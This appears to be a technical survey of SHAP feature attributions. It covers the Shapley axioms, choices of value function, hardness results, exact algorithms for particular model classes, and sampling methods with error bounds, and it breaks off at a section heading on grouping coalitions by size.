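# Approximating SHAP values in large models: methods, preserved axioms and error bounds

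## SHAP values and the game behind them

SHAP values divide one prediction of a machine-learning model among its inputs. If a bank's model scores a loan applicant 30 points below average, the applicant's SHAP values might be −25 for existing debt, −10 for a short credit history and +5 for income. Researchers call the inputs features and any such division a feature attribution.

The rule for the division comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together might share it. Lloyd Shapley set out the rule in 1953 in *A value for n-person games* (Cambridge University Press edition, 2009). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace its use for explaining single predictions to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who sampled subsets of features to avoid going through every subset. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting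 Model Predictions*, later coined the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and showed that six existing methods shared one form, a constant plus one number for each feature present.

An exact calculation of SHAP values generally needs twice as many model evaluations for each added feature, so people use approximations for large models. The values themselves have an exact definition and can be calculated by hand in a small example.

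### Features as players

A cooperative game consists of n players and a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the players, called a coalition. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) describes games whose players are training examples or the models in an ensemble. In the SHAP game, the players are the features of one particular input, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S take their actual values. The value of the empty coalition is the model's average output, called the baseline, and the value of the full coalition is the model's prediction for that input. SHAP values divide the difference between the prediction and the baseline among the features.

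Take the model f(x) = 4x1 + 2x2 + 6x1x2, where x1, x2 and x3 are independent fair coins that land on +1 or −1. The formula does not include x3. The input to explain is (1,1,1), where f = 4 + 2 + 6 = 12. An unknown coin averages to 0, and because the coins are independent, so does any product that contains one. Therefore, v(S) is the sum of the terms that contain no unknown coin.

| Coalition S | Terms that remain | v(S) |
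|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | 0 |
| {1} | 4x1 | 4 |
| {2} | 2x2 | 2 |
| {3} | none | 0 |
| {1,2} | 4x1 + 2x2 + 6x1x2 | 12 |
| {1,3} | 4x1 | 4 |
| {2,3} | 2x2 | 2 |
| {1,2,3} | 4x1 + 2x2 + 6x1x2 | 12 |

Adding feature 1 to the empty coalition raises the value from 0 to 4. Adding it to {2} raises the value from 2 to 12. The change v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the marginal contribution of feature i to S, and since it depends on what S already contains, there is no single number yet that deserves to be called the contribution of feature 1. Shapley's solution amounts to letting the players join one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds:

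φ_i = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orderings π, of [ v(P_i(π) ∪ {i}) − v(P_i(π)) ]

Here φ_i is the Shapley value of feature i, P_i(π) is the set of features that come before i in the ordering π, and n! is the number of orderings of n features, so three features have six orderings.

| Ordering | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
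| 2, 1, 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 0 |

So the exact SHAP values are 7, 5 and 0. They add up to 12, the prediction minus a baseline of 0.

There is some repetition in the table, because a marginal contribution depends only on which features came earlier and not on how they were arranged among themselves. Grouping the orderings by that earlier set gives the second form of the same quantity:

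φ_i = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The weight is the share of the n! orderings in which exactly the members of S precede i. The members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways, and the features after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for a coalition of one and 1/3 for a coalition of two. For feature 1, the coalitions ∅, {2}, {3} and {2,3} give 4/3 + 10/6 + 4/6 + 10/3 = 7, as before. Sarpong and Commey point out that the ordering form suits sampling better, since a computer can draw orderings at random and average i's contributions over them.

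The interaction term 6x1x2 adds nothing until both features are present, so the feature that joins later gets the whole 6. Each feature joins later in half of the orderings, so each gets an average of 3 from this term. The SHAP values are therefore 4 + 3 = 7 for feature 1 and 2 + 3 = 5 for feature 2.

### Four axioms and one rule

One could split the 12 in other ways. The argument for Shapley's way is that no other rule has all of four properties, which the literature calls axioms. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, state them for games with v(∅) = 0, which for a model means subtracting the baseline first:

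- Efficiency: the attributions add up exactly to the value of the full coalition, that is, to the prediction minus the baseline.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every coalition receive equal attributions.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the value of any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: the attributions of a sum of games are the sums of their attributions. Biccari and colleagues, like most authors, ask for full linearity, so that multiplying a game by a constant also multiplies its attributions.

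The efficiency axiom requires the SHAP values to add up to the total being divided among the features. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with computing time.

Shapley proved that the average over orderings is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms on every game, though his own list had only three. Sobolev's Encyclopedia of Mathematics article, *Shapley value*, gives a version in which one axiom covers both efficiency and the null player. This axiom requires that if the members of T alone determine the value of every coalition, their shares add up to v(T).

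In the coin example, the Shapley values follow from the axioms without any averaging. The game is a sum of three simpler ones. The first is worth 4 to any coalition that contains feature 1, so features 2 and 3 are null players and feature 1 must receive the full 4. The second is worth 2 to any coalition that contains feature 2, so feature 2 must receive the full 2 by the same reasoning. The third is worth 6 to any coalition that contains both features 1 and 2, which are interchangeable and must receive 3 each. By additivity, features 1, 2 and 3 receive 7, 5 and 0.

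Lundberg and Lee derived uniqueness from a somewhat different list of axioms. The main one is consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample to their claim that these axioms make symmetry redundant. In the coins example, a rule that always adds the features in the order 1, 2, 3 returns 4, 8 and 0. The rule is consistent and its shares always add up to the total, but it assigns the whole interaction to feature 2 solely because of that feature's position in the order.

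### Three meanings of a missing feature

The theorem determines how to divide the value of a game, but the game itself must be chosen. Most models cannot run on partial input, so the analyst has to define what v(S) means when features are missing. Three definitions are common.

The fixed-baseline value function replaces the features outside S with their values from a single reference input. The marginal value function draws those values from the data, ignoring the features in S, and averages the model's output over many draws. This is the same as averaging the fixed-baseline game over many reference inputs. The conditional value function is the model's expected output given that the features in S equal their actual values, so it averages only over values that fit those features.

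When the features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions coincide, so the coin example has one set of exact values under both. A fixed baseline may still give different values. With the reference (−1,−1,−1), the coin model's attributions are 8, 4 and 0.

With dependent features, all three can differ. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use the example of a moving company whose model hires every man and no woman. Of the people in its data, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, 10% are women who don't, and none are women who lift well. The model recommends a man who lifts well, with a score of 1. The task is to divide that score between his sex and his lifting ability.

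| Value function | v(∅) | v({male}) | v({lifter}) | v(both) | SHAP value, male | SHAP value, lifter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (a woman, not a good lifter) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The conditional row gives lifting half the credit although the model ignores lifting. Every good lifter in the data is a man, so learning that the applicant lifts well raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1. Merrick and Taly regard this attribution as misleading, particularly for anyone checking the model for bias, because the model uses only sex. The marginal row avoids this problem, but computing v({lifter}) requires running the model on women who lift well, and the data contain no such women.

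No axiom fails in the conditional row. Lifting is not a null player in that game, since it moves the value from 0.9 to 1. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, stress that the axioms always hold for the game but may not hold for the model in the way one might expect. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, go further and call the uniqueness result meaningless when so many games are available. That seems too strong, because the theorem still gives a unique rule once someone has chosen v. But a feature's SHAP value is still incomplete unless one states which value function was used. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither the marginal nor the conditional version is right in general. The marginal version describes what the model computes. The conditional version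 also reflects information from correlated features, which Chen and colleagues consider useful for detecting a model that relies on a protected characteristic by proxy.

The name SHAP is used for both the conditional and the marginal versions. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation, but to compute them they assumed independent features and used the marginal expectation, as their KernelSHAP method does. When features are correlated, more computation will not remove the difference between 0.1 and 0.05, because each value is exact under a different definition.

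### Two separate errors

After the value function is chosen, an approximation can still go wrong in estimating v(S) for a given coalition or in choosing which coalitions to evaluate. Chen and colleagues sort 24 algorithms by how they handle each of these steps.

The coin example shows the difference. Its marginal values average over four equally likely references for the first two coins. The attributions are 0 and 0 against (1,1), 0 and 16 against (1,−1), 20 and 0 against (−1,1), and 8 and 4 against (−1,−1), which average to 7 and 5. A program that samples only (1,−1) and (−1,1) gets 10 and 8. The baseline v(∅) is −6 in this sample instead of 0, which adds 3 to each attribution.

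Errors of this kind can be large in practice. Merrick and Taly explained one prediction of 210 hourly bike rentals. With 100 sampled reference inputs, the 95% confidence interval for the attribution to the hour of day ran from −36 to 15 rentals. With the full test set, it ran from 0.0 to 5.1.

The conditional value function is even harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone else in a dataset has exactly that height, so there is almost nothing to average over. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the extreme case, in which every feature value of an input is unique in the data. The only matching row is then the input itself, so v(S) equals the prediction for every non-empty S, and all features receive identical attributions regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to a diabetes dataset with ten features produced this result.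 Fitted models of the conditional distribution help, but their error is difficult to measure because the true conditional expectation is almost never known.

Biccari and colleagues prove that if every v(S) is off by at most ε, every SHAP value is off by at most 2ε, however many features there are. This is because a SHAP value is a weighted average of differences between two values of v, the weights sum to 1, and each difference can be off by at most 2ε. The result also covers models with several outputs.

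The second error arises even when every v(S) is exact. A program that uses only the ordering 1, 2, 3 reports 4, 8 and 0 for the coins, and one that uses only 2, 1, 3 reports 10, 2 and 0. Both sets add up to 12, so checking the total would not reveal the error. Using more orderings fixes this error but not the first. For example, a program that samples the references (1,−1) and (−1,1) and uses all six orderings still returns 10, 8 and 0.

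## Why exact computation does not scale

The coin model's table has eight rows, one per coalition, and each added feature would double that number. With 30 features there are 2^30 rows, a little over a billion, and a model that takes one millisecond per run needs about 12 days to fill them in. With 100 features there are about 10^30 rows, and the same model would need about 4 × 10^19 years. These times are optimistic because they assume that one run gives one v(S). The marginal value function with 100 reference inputs needs 100 runs for each v(S), which increases the 12 days to more than three years.

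An algorithm that can only query the model must evaluate every coalition to compute exact Shapley values. The formula for φ_i gives every coalition's value a nonzero weight, so two games that differ in the value of a single coalition have different Shapley values. An algorithm that skips that coalition cannot distinguish the two games. An algorithm that reads the model's internals can sometimes avoid this work, just as splitting the coin formula into three simpler games gave the answer without a table. Such shortcuts exist for linear models and regression trees, but almost certainly not for logistic regression.

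### Counting problems

Complexity theorists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class #P ("sharp P") contains problems of counting solutions, where a fast algorithm can check any proposed solution. One example is counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, note that researchers widely believe no such algorithm exists. NP-hardness is the corresponding notion for deciding whether a solution exists, and coNP-hardness for deciding whether none exists.

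Computing exact SHAP values can be at least as hard as counting the inputs for which a model outputs 1. Suppose a model outputs 0 or 1 and its n features are independent fair coin flips. The baseline is the model's average output, so multiplying it by 2^n gives the count. By the efficiency axiom, the baseline equals the prediction for any input minus the sum of that input's SHAP values, so anyone who can compute those values can also compute the count.

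### As hard as the model's average

Computing SHAP values is at least as hard as computing the model's average output. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that it is no harder when features are independent, because any fast method for computing the average then yields a fast method for computing SHAP values.

The proof uses the fact that a coalition's weight in the Shapley formula depends only on its size. For feature i, it therefore needs only n numbers, the total of the feature's marginal contributions over all coalitions of each size. The remaining task is to compute these totals without enumerating the coalitions.

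In the coin model, fixing x1 at +1 gives 4 + 8x2, and fixing it at −1 gives −4 − 4x2. The difference is G = 8 + 12x2. When coin 1 is unknown, it shows −1 half of the time, so the marginal contribution of feature 1 to a coalition S is half the average of G given the coins in S. V_k denotes the sum of these averages of G over all coalitions of k of the other two coins.

Now load the other coins. Choose a number z > 0 and, independently for each coin, force it to its actual value with probability z/(1+z), and otherwise toss it as usual. A coin that used to show its actual value with probability p now shows it with probability (p+z)/(1+z). The forced coins form a random coalition, and with r coins in play, any particular coalition of size k comes up with probability z^k/(1+z)^r. So E_z[G], the plain average of G under the loaded coins, satisfies

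(1+z)^r × E_z[G] = V_0 + V_1 z + … + V_r z^r

Each choice of z gives one linear equation in the r+1 unknown totals, so r+1 shifted distributions give enough equations. Their coefficients form a Vandermonde matrix, in which each row holds the successive powers of one number. Such a matrix is always invertible when the numbers differ. For the coins, z = 1, 2 and 3 raise the chance of +1 to 3/4, 5/6 and 7/8, and the averages of G are 14, 16 and 17:

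| z | Equation |
|---|---|
| 1 | V_0 + V_1 + V_2 = 4 × 14 = 56 |
| 2 | V_0 + 2V_1 + 4V_2 = 9 × 16 = 144 |
| 3 | V_0 + 3V_1 + 9V_2 = 16 × 17 = 272 |

Solving the equations gives 8, 28 and 20. Halving these and applying the Shapley weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 gives 4/3 + 14/6 + 10/3 = 7, the exact SHAP value of feature 1. In general, the method computes a number of averages proportional to n and takes about n³ steps to solve the equations. Features with more than two values need one extra step, which merges all values other than the actual one.

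The theorem separates models by how hard it is to compute their average output. This is easy for linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees and factorization machines (linear models with pairwise interactions). It is hard for logistic regression, which is surprising because that model just adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability.

Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the exact average output of a logistic regression is #P-hard. They start from a #P-hard counting problem, which asks how many subsets of some whole numbers add up to exactly half of the total. Each number becomes a feature that is present or absent with equal chance, and the weights are so large that the output is almost 1 when the chosen numbers exceed half the total and almost 0 otherwise. For the numbers 1, 1 and 2, three of the eight subsets sum to more than 2, so the average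 output is almost exactly 3/8. A subset and its complement together contribute almost 1, unless they split the total evenly, in which case they contribute almost 0. With no even split, the average would be almost 4/8, so the shortfall of 1/8 means that one pair, {1,1} and {2}, splits the total evenly. Computing the exact average therefore solves the counting problem. The same hardness result holds for networks with sigmoid units, which include logistic regression as the one-unit case, and for naive Bayes classifiers, which compute the same kind of function.

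The problem remains under other attribution rules. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) extends the link with averages to other indices, including the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally.

### When features depend on one another

With dependent features and the conditional value function, SHAP values can be hard to compute even for a trivial model. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that returns a single feature, under a naive Bayes distribution where that feature influences all the others, which are otherwise independent. Each v(S) is easy to compute, yet deciding whether the returned feature's SHAP value exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard. This is because the probability of that feature, given the known ones, is a logistic function of a sum over the coalition, which leads to the same subset puzzle as before, with coalitions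 in place of inputs.

The empirical distribution gives each row of a dataset equal probability. Computing exact conditional SHAP values under this distribution is also #P-hard, even for models that return the value of a single feature. One pass over the rows is enough to compute any one v(S) or the average of any model. The difficulty is the sum over coalitions, since each coalition can match a different set of rows.

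The marginal value function avoids much of this difficulty. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the three value functions across model classes and data distributions. The most general distribution it covers is the hidden Markov model (HMM), in which a chain of unobserved states generates the features one after another. Independent features and empirical datasets are special cases of the HMM.

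| Model | Fixed baseline | Marginal, HMM data | Conditional, independent features | Conditional, HMM data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, regression tree ensembles | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | #P-hard |
| Tree ensembles that vote on a class | NP-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Sigmoid networks | not polynomial unless P = coNP | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
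| Recurrent ReLU networks | coNP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In the top row, the value function determines whether exact SHAP values can be computed efficiently. For a regression forest on correlated data, the exact marginal values can be, but there is no known efficient method for the exact conditional values.

The gap between the two kinds of tree ensemble comes from the additivity axiom. A regression ensemble adds up its trees, so its SHAP values are the sums of the trees' SHAP values. A voting ensemble applies a threshold to the sum, so its SHAP values can't be computed this way. Marzouk and colleagues show that exact computation is then NP-hard by encoding a logical formula in a forest. Each clause gets one tree, which votes 1 if the clause holds and an extra feature is on. They then add trees that always vote 0, enough of them that the forest outputs 1 only when every clause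 tree votes 1. With an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, each coalition corresponds to one truth assignment. The extra feature's SHAP value is positive exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so computing it would solve the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard.

Exact SHAP values are hard to compute for neural networks because a network can imitate a voting game, in which each player has a number of votes and a motion needs a quota to pass. A player whose votes never affect the outcome is a null player. Deciding whether a given player is null is coNP-complete, and an exact SHAP value could be used to decide this. The problem is hard even with a fixed baseline, where a single run of the network gives v(S) without averaging.

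The same pattern appears in generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature and are often regarded as interpretable. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) assume independent features and find that, when each feature has a short list of possible values, computing exact SHAP values takes polynomial time for regression but is #P-complete for classification. Longer lists can make regression hard too. If a feature ranges over all numbers of a given length and its curve is a neural network or a boosted tree ensemble, even averaging that curve is intractable. Regression remains tractable when the curves are splines.

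### Models with exact algorithms

For a linear model with weights w_i, the marginal SHAP value of feature i is w_i times the difference between the feature's actual value and its average, because the other features' terms cancel out of every marginal contribution.

A decision tree's average output is easy to compute because each input ends in exactly one leaf. With independent features, the average is the sum over leaves of the leaf's value times the probability of its path. Arenas and colleagues extend this idea to a broad class of logical circuits, in which the inputs of an AND gate share no features and the inputs of an OR gate are never true together. Averages therefore multiply at AND gates and add at OR gates, and their algorithm carries one total per coalition size up through the circuit. If either condition is dropped, the problem is #P-hard.

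Lundberg, Erion and Lee proposed TreeSHAP, the standard tool for trees, in 2018 and claimed that it computes exact conditional SHAP values in polynomial time. At a split on a known feature, its original, path-dependent version follows the input's branch. At a split on a missing feature, it averages both branches, weighted by how many training rows went each way. Van den Broeck and colleagues give a counterexample with two dependent features and six rows of data: (0,0) twice, (0,1) once, (1,0) once and (1,1) twice. The tree splits on feature 1 and then on feature 2. If only feature 2 is known, with value 0, the conditional expectation gives the leaf (0,0) a weight of 2/3, since two of the three matching rows are there, but TreeSHAP gives it 1/2.

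To see the effect on attributions, suppose the model returns 1 for (0,0) and 0 otherwise, and we explain the input (0,0). The two features are symmetric in both the model and the data.

| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | SHAP value, feature 1 | SHAP value, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Marginal | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
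| Path-dependent | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 5/12 | 1/4 |

Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the conditional value for the feature at the top of the tree and the marginal value for the one below it. A tree that computes the same function but splits on feature 2 first would swap the credits. Arenas and colleagues call the algorithm incorrect, and they are right if it is meant to compute conditional SHAP values. An efficient exact fix is unlikely because computing those values is #P-hard. The algorithm does compute exact Shapley values, but of a game that depends on the order of the splits. The other version of TreeSHAP, which averages over a background dataset, does not depend on that order. Marzouk and colleagues confirm that it returns exact marginal SHAP values in polynomial time, and they extend the result to HMM data.

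Another tractable family consists of product games, in which v(S) is a product with one factor per feature: u_j if feature j is known and ũ_j if it is missing. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, reduce their Shapley values to a one-dimensional integral:

φ_i = (u_i − ũ_i) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of the product, over all j ≠ i, of [ (1 − t) ũ_j + t u_j ] dt

This holds because we can give every feature an independent random arrival time between 0 and 1, which makes the order of arrival a random ordering. If feature i arrives at time t, each other feature has already arrived with probability t, so that feature's average factor is the term in square brackets. Integrating over t averages over all orderings. In the coin model, the term 6x1x2 is 6 times a product game in which features 1 and 2 have factor 1 when known and 0 when missing, and feature 3 always has factor 1. The share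 of feature 1 is 6 × ∫ t dt = 3, as before.

The function inside the integral is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule that evaluates a function at specially chosen points, integrates such a polynomial exactly with n/2 points, rounded up. The products for different features differ by only one factor, so most of the computation can be shared and the total grows with n² instead of 2^n. The method also avoids solving the Vandermonde system, which can badly amplify rounding errors. In a test on a survival model with 396,065 features and 30 reference patients, the exact rule needed 198,033 points and took about 311 seconds per patient on a graphics processor. Allowing a certified error of at most 10^-6 reduced the time to 0.36 seconds.

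Because SHAP values are additive, QuadraSHAP also handles sums of product games, which include rule and tree ensembles, many kernel methods and regression models whose output is an exponential. In logistic regression, the log-odds are linear, so their SHAP values are immediate. The odds are a product of one exponential per feature, so QuadraSHAP can explain them exactly. Computing exact SHAP values is #P-hard only for the probability itself. These are three different games, however, so attributions that add up to a change in odds do not determine how to divide a change in probability among the features.

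Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues use a similar structure in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*. A Gaussian process predicts a probability distribution for the output instead of one number. The FANOVA version writes the predicted function as a sum of components f_T, one for every subset T of the features, each of which averages to zero over any of its features. The value function v(S) is the sum of the components whose features all lie in S, so the Shapley value of feature i is the sum of f_T/|T| over all subsets T that contain i. In the coin model, this formula gives feature 1 a Shapley value of 4 + 6/2 = 7.

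There are 2^n components, but each is a weighted sum, over the training points, of products with one factor per feature. All products of the same size add up to an elementary symmetric polynomial, which Newton's identities compute from sums of powers. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the products of pairs add up to 2 + 3 + 6 = 11, which is also (6² − 14)/2, where 6 is the sum of the numbers and 14 the sum of their squares. The computing time grows with the square of the number of features, and the algorithm also returns the variance of each attribution. But the method requires a value function that treats missing features as if they were independent.

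Researchers continue to find exact algorithms for more kinds of models. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) gives them for models built from chains and grids of small arrays, and identifies width as the main obstacle to exact computation for neural networks with binary weights.

### What hardness does not rule out

A hardness result covers the worst case in a class of models, which can be unusual. For example, the logistic regression that solves the subset puzzle has enormous weights, and with 30 features, one more solution to the puzzle changes the model's average output by about 5 × 10^-10. Bassan and colleagues find that exact SHAP values for additive classifiers become feasible to compute when each feature has a short list of possible values and the coefficients are rounded to low precision.

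The difficulty of approximating Shapley values also depends on how error is measured. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) explains why a multiplicative guarantee, which keeps every estimate within a constant factor of the true value, is infeasible. If a game is 0 for every coalition, all its Shapley values are 0, but if a single coalition has a nonzero value, its members have nonzero Shapley values. An estimate within a constant factor must be exactly 0 in the first game and nonzero in the second, so it must detect whether the exceptional coalition exists. This takes about 2^n evaluations with query access and is NP-hard if the game is given as a logical circuit. But with 30 features and an exceptional coalition of 15 with value 1, its members' Shapley values are only about 4 × 10^-10, so reporting 0 for every feature gives an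 additive error that is negligible for most purposes.

Arenas and colleagues prove a similar limit for logical formulas that are an OR of ANDs. Fast randomized algorithms can estimate, to within any chosen percentage, how many inputs such a formula accepts, but under standard assumptions none can do the same for its SHAP values, even if each AND joins at most two features and nothing is negated. They also show that no fast algorithm can reliably decide which of two features has the larger SHAP value. This second result matters more in practice because many users look only at the ranking, and a small additive error can reverse two features that are nearly tied.

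Additive guarantees are much easier to obtain. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024) shows that, in games whose players are facts in a database, the average over sampled orderings is within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ after a number of orderings proportional to log(1/δ)/ε². The bound requires that v(S) be fast to compute and that marginal contributions stay within a fixed range. If the nonzero Shapley values also cannot be too small, the additive guarantee becomes a multiplicative one. The bound for a single player does not depend on the number of players, but halving the error takes four times as many orderings.

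## Averaging over sampled feature orderings and coalitions

Permutation sampling estimates SHAP values by averaging over a random sample of the feature orderings instead of all of them. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) traces the Monte Carlo approach to Mann and Shapley, who used it on electoral college voting games in 1960. Castro, Gómez and Tejada analysed it for games in general in 2009, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko used it to explain model predictions.

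The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw one of the n! orderings at random, with equal probability.
2. Evaluate v(∅), then add the features one by one in that order and evaluate v after each addition.
3. Credit each feature with the change in v when it joined.
4. Repeat for M orderings and average each feature's credits.

In the coin model, the ordering 2, 3, 1 produces the values 0, 2, 2 and 12, so feature 2 gets 2, feature 3 gets 0 and feature 1 gets 10. One ordering takes n + 1 evaluations, or n if the program already has v(∅). Computing the n marginal contributions separately would take 2n, but consecutive contributions in an ordering share a value.

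The estimates are unbiased, meaning they are correct on average over the random draws, but their noise shrinks slowly. Feature 1 contributes 4 in half of the orderings and 10 in the other half, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 3, and the standard error after M orderings is 3/√M. That is 0.3 after 100 orderings and 0.03 after 10,000.

These figures assume exact values of v(S). With the marginal value function, a program can instead draw a new reference input for each ordering and take the missing features from it. The estimate stays unbiased because the marginal SHAP values are averages of single-reference attributions. Each evaluation takes only one model run, but the estimate is noisier, with the contributions of feature 1 ranging from −4 to 20 instead of from 4 to 10.

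### Reversed orderings

The ordering 1, 2, 3 gives coins 1, 2 and 3 marginal contributions of 4, 8 and 0 respectively, and the reverse ordering gives them 10, 2 and 0. The means, 7, 5 and 0, are the exact Shapley values. Averaging any other ordering of the coins with its reverse would give the same result.

Suppose v(S) is a sum of terms that each involve one or two features. Every ordering credits a one-feature term to its feature and a term that joins features i and k entirely to whichever comes later. Reversing the ordering swaps their positions, so averaging the two orderings gives each feature half of the joint term, which is its Shapley share.

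If a game has no interactions beyond pairs of features, one feature ordering and its reverse give the exact SHAP values. The manual of the SHAP software stated this result without proof, and Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved it in *Shapley Values*. With 100 features there can be 4,950 pairwise interactions, but the two orderings need only 200 evaluations. The paper also proves that regression on coalitions paired with their complements is exact for such games.

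Averaging one ordering with its reverse may not give exact Shapley values when three features interact. Take a game worth 6 only when all three features are present, so that each has a Shapley value of 2. The last feature to arrive gets the 6, so the orderings 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 average to 3, 0 and 3. The error is confined to features involved in higher-order interactions. Mayer and Wüthrich tested a game with five features, in which features 1 and 2 interacted only with each other and the other three had higher-order interactions. One ordering and its reverse gave exact values for features 1 and 2, but 1.48 instead of 0.60 for feature 4.

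Statisticians call this kind of pairing antithetic sampling. If σ² is the variance of a feature's contribution across orderings, M orderings drawn as M/2 reversed pairs give an estimate with variance

(σ²/M) × (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the feature's contribution in an ordering and in its reverse. For pairwise games ρ = −1 and the variance vanishes. For a single term that needs k features at once, ρ = −1/(k − 1), so reversal halves the variance for three-way terms and removes only a ninth of it for ten-way terms.

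Pairing each ordering with its reverse can even make the estimate worse. Suppose any one or two of three interchangeable features are worth 1 and all three are worth 2. The first and last features in an ordering each get 1 and the middle one gets 0, so the reverse ordering gives the same values. Then ρ = 1, so half of the evaluations are wasted.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the idea from pairs of orderings to the whole sample. Their kernel herding method picks each new ordering to differ as much as possible from the earlier ones, measured by how many pairs of features appear in the opposite order. Under mild conditions, the error for M orderings then shrinks in proportion to 1/M instead of 1/√M. Choosing the orderings takes extra computation, which is worthwhile when model evaluations are slow.

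### How many orderings are enough

Castro and his co-authors derived an error estimate from the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many samples follow a bell curve. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, object that this holds only in the limit and leaves the remaining error for a finite sample unknown. They instead use Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any number of samples.

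Suppose that the marginal contributions of feature i always lie in an interval of width R. The orderings are independent, so the M sampled contributions of feature i are too. If φ̂_i is their average, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|φ̂_i − φ_i| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Mε²/R²)

The n estimates share the same orderings, so they depend on one another. That does not matter here, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any of the n estimates is off by ε or more is therefore at most 2n exp(−2Mε²/R²). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for M gives

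M ≥ (R²/2ε²) × ln(2n/δ)

For 100 features, R = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the first factor is 200 and the logarithm is 8.29, so 1,659 orderings are enough. The number of features affects the required number of orderings only through the logarithm, as does the number of outputs in models with several, but the computation per ordering still grows with n.

| Features | Orderings | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
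| 10 | 1,199 | 11,990 |
| 100 | 1,659 | 165,900 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 2.1 million |
| 10,000 | 2,580 | 25.8 million |

At one millisecond per evaluation, 100 features take under three minutes and 10,000 take about seven hours.

R = 1 is too small for a model that outputs a probability. A feature can raise or lower the output by up to 1, so R = 2 and the bound requires four times as many orderings. Pairing each ordering with its reverse does not improve the guarantee, because in the worst case the feature's marginal contribution is the same in both.

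An error of 0.05 may be too large to be useful, because if the prediction exceeds the baseline by at most 1, the SHAP values of 100 features average at most 0.01. Reducing the error bound ε to 0.005 multiplies the number of evaluations by 100, to 16.6 million. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) sets a similarly strict target because it requires the whole vector of n errors to have Euclidean length at most ε. Keeping each error below ε/√n is enough to meet this target, but it multiplies the number of sampled orderings, M, by n. This is why some papers report that permutation sampling needs on the order of n² log n evaluations and others n log n.

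*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) studies games whose players are dataset owners and whose payoff is the quality of a model trained on the pooled data. Under the paper's assumptions, an owner's Shapley value falls in proportion to (log n)/n as the number of owners n grows. An estimate's absolute error can therefore tend to zero and still be large relative to the value.

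Hoeffding's bound is pessimistic because it uses only the range of a feature's contributions. If their standard deviation σ is known, Maleki and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to show that M ≥ σ²/(δε²) orderings suffice for that feature. With σ = 0.1 and the same ε and δ, this gives 80 orderings, compared with 738 from Hoeffding's inequality. With σ = 0.5, the largest possible value when R = 1, it gives 2,000.

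### Grouping coalitions by size

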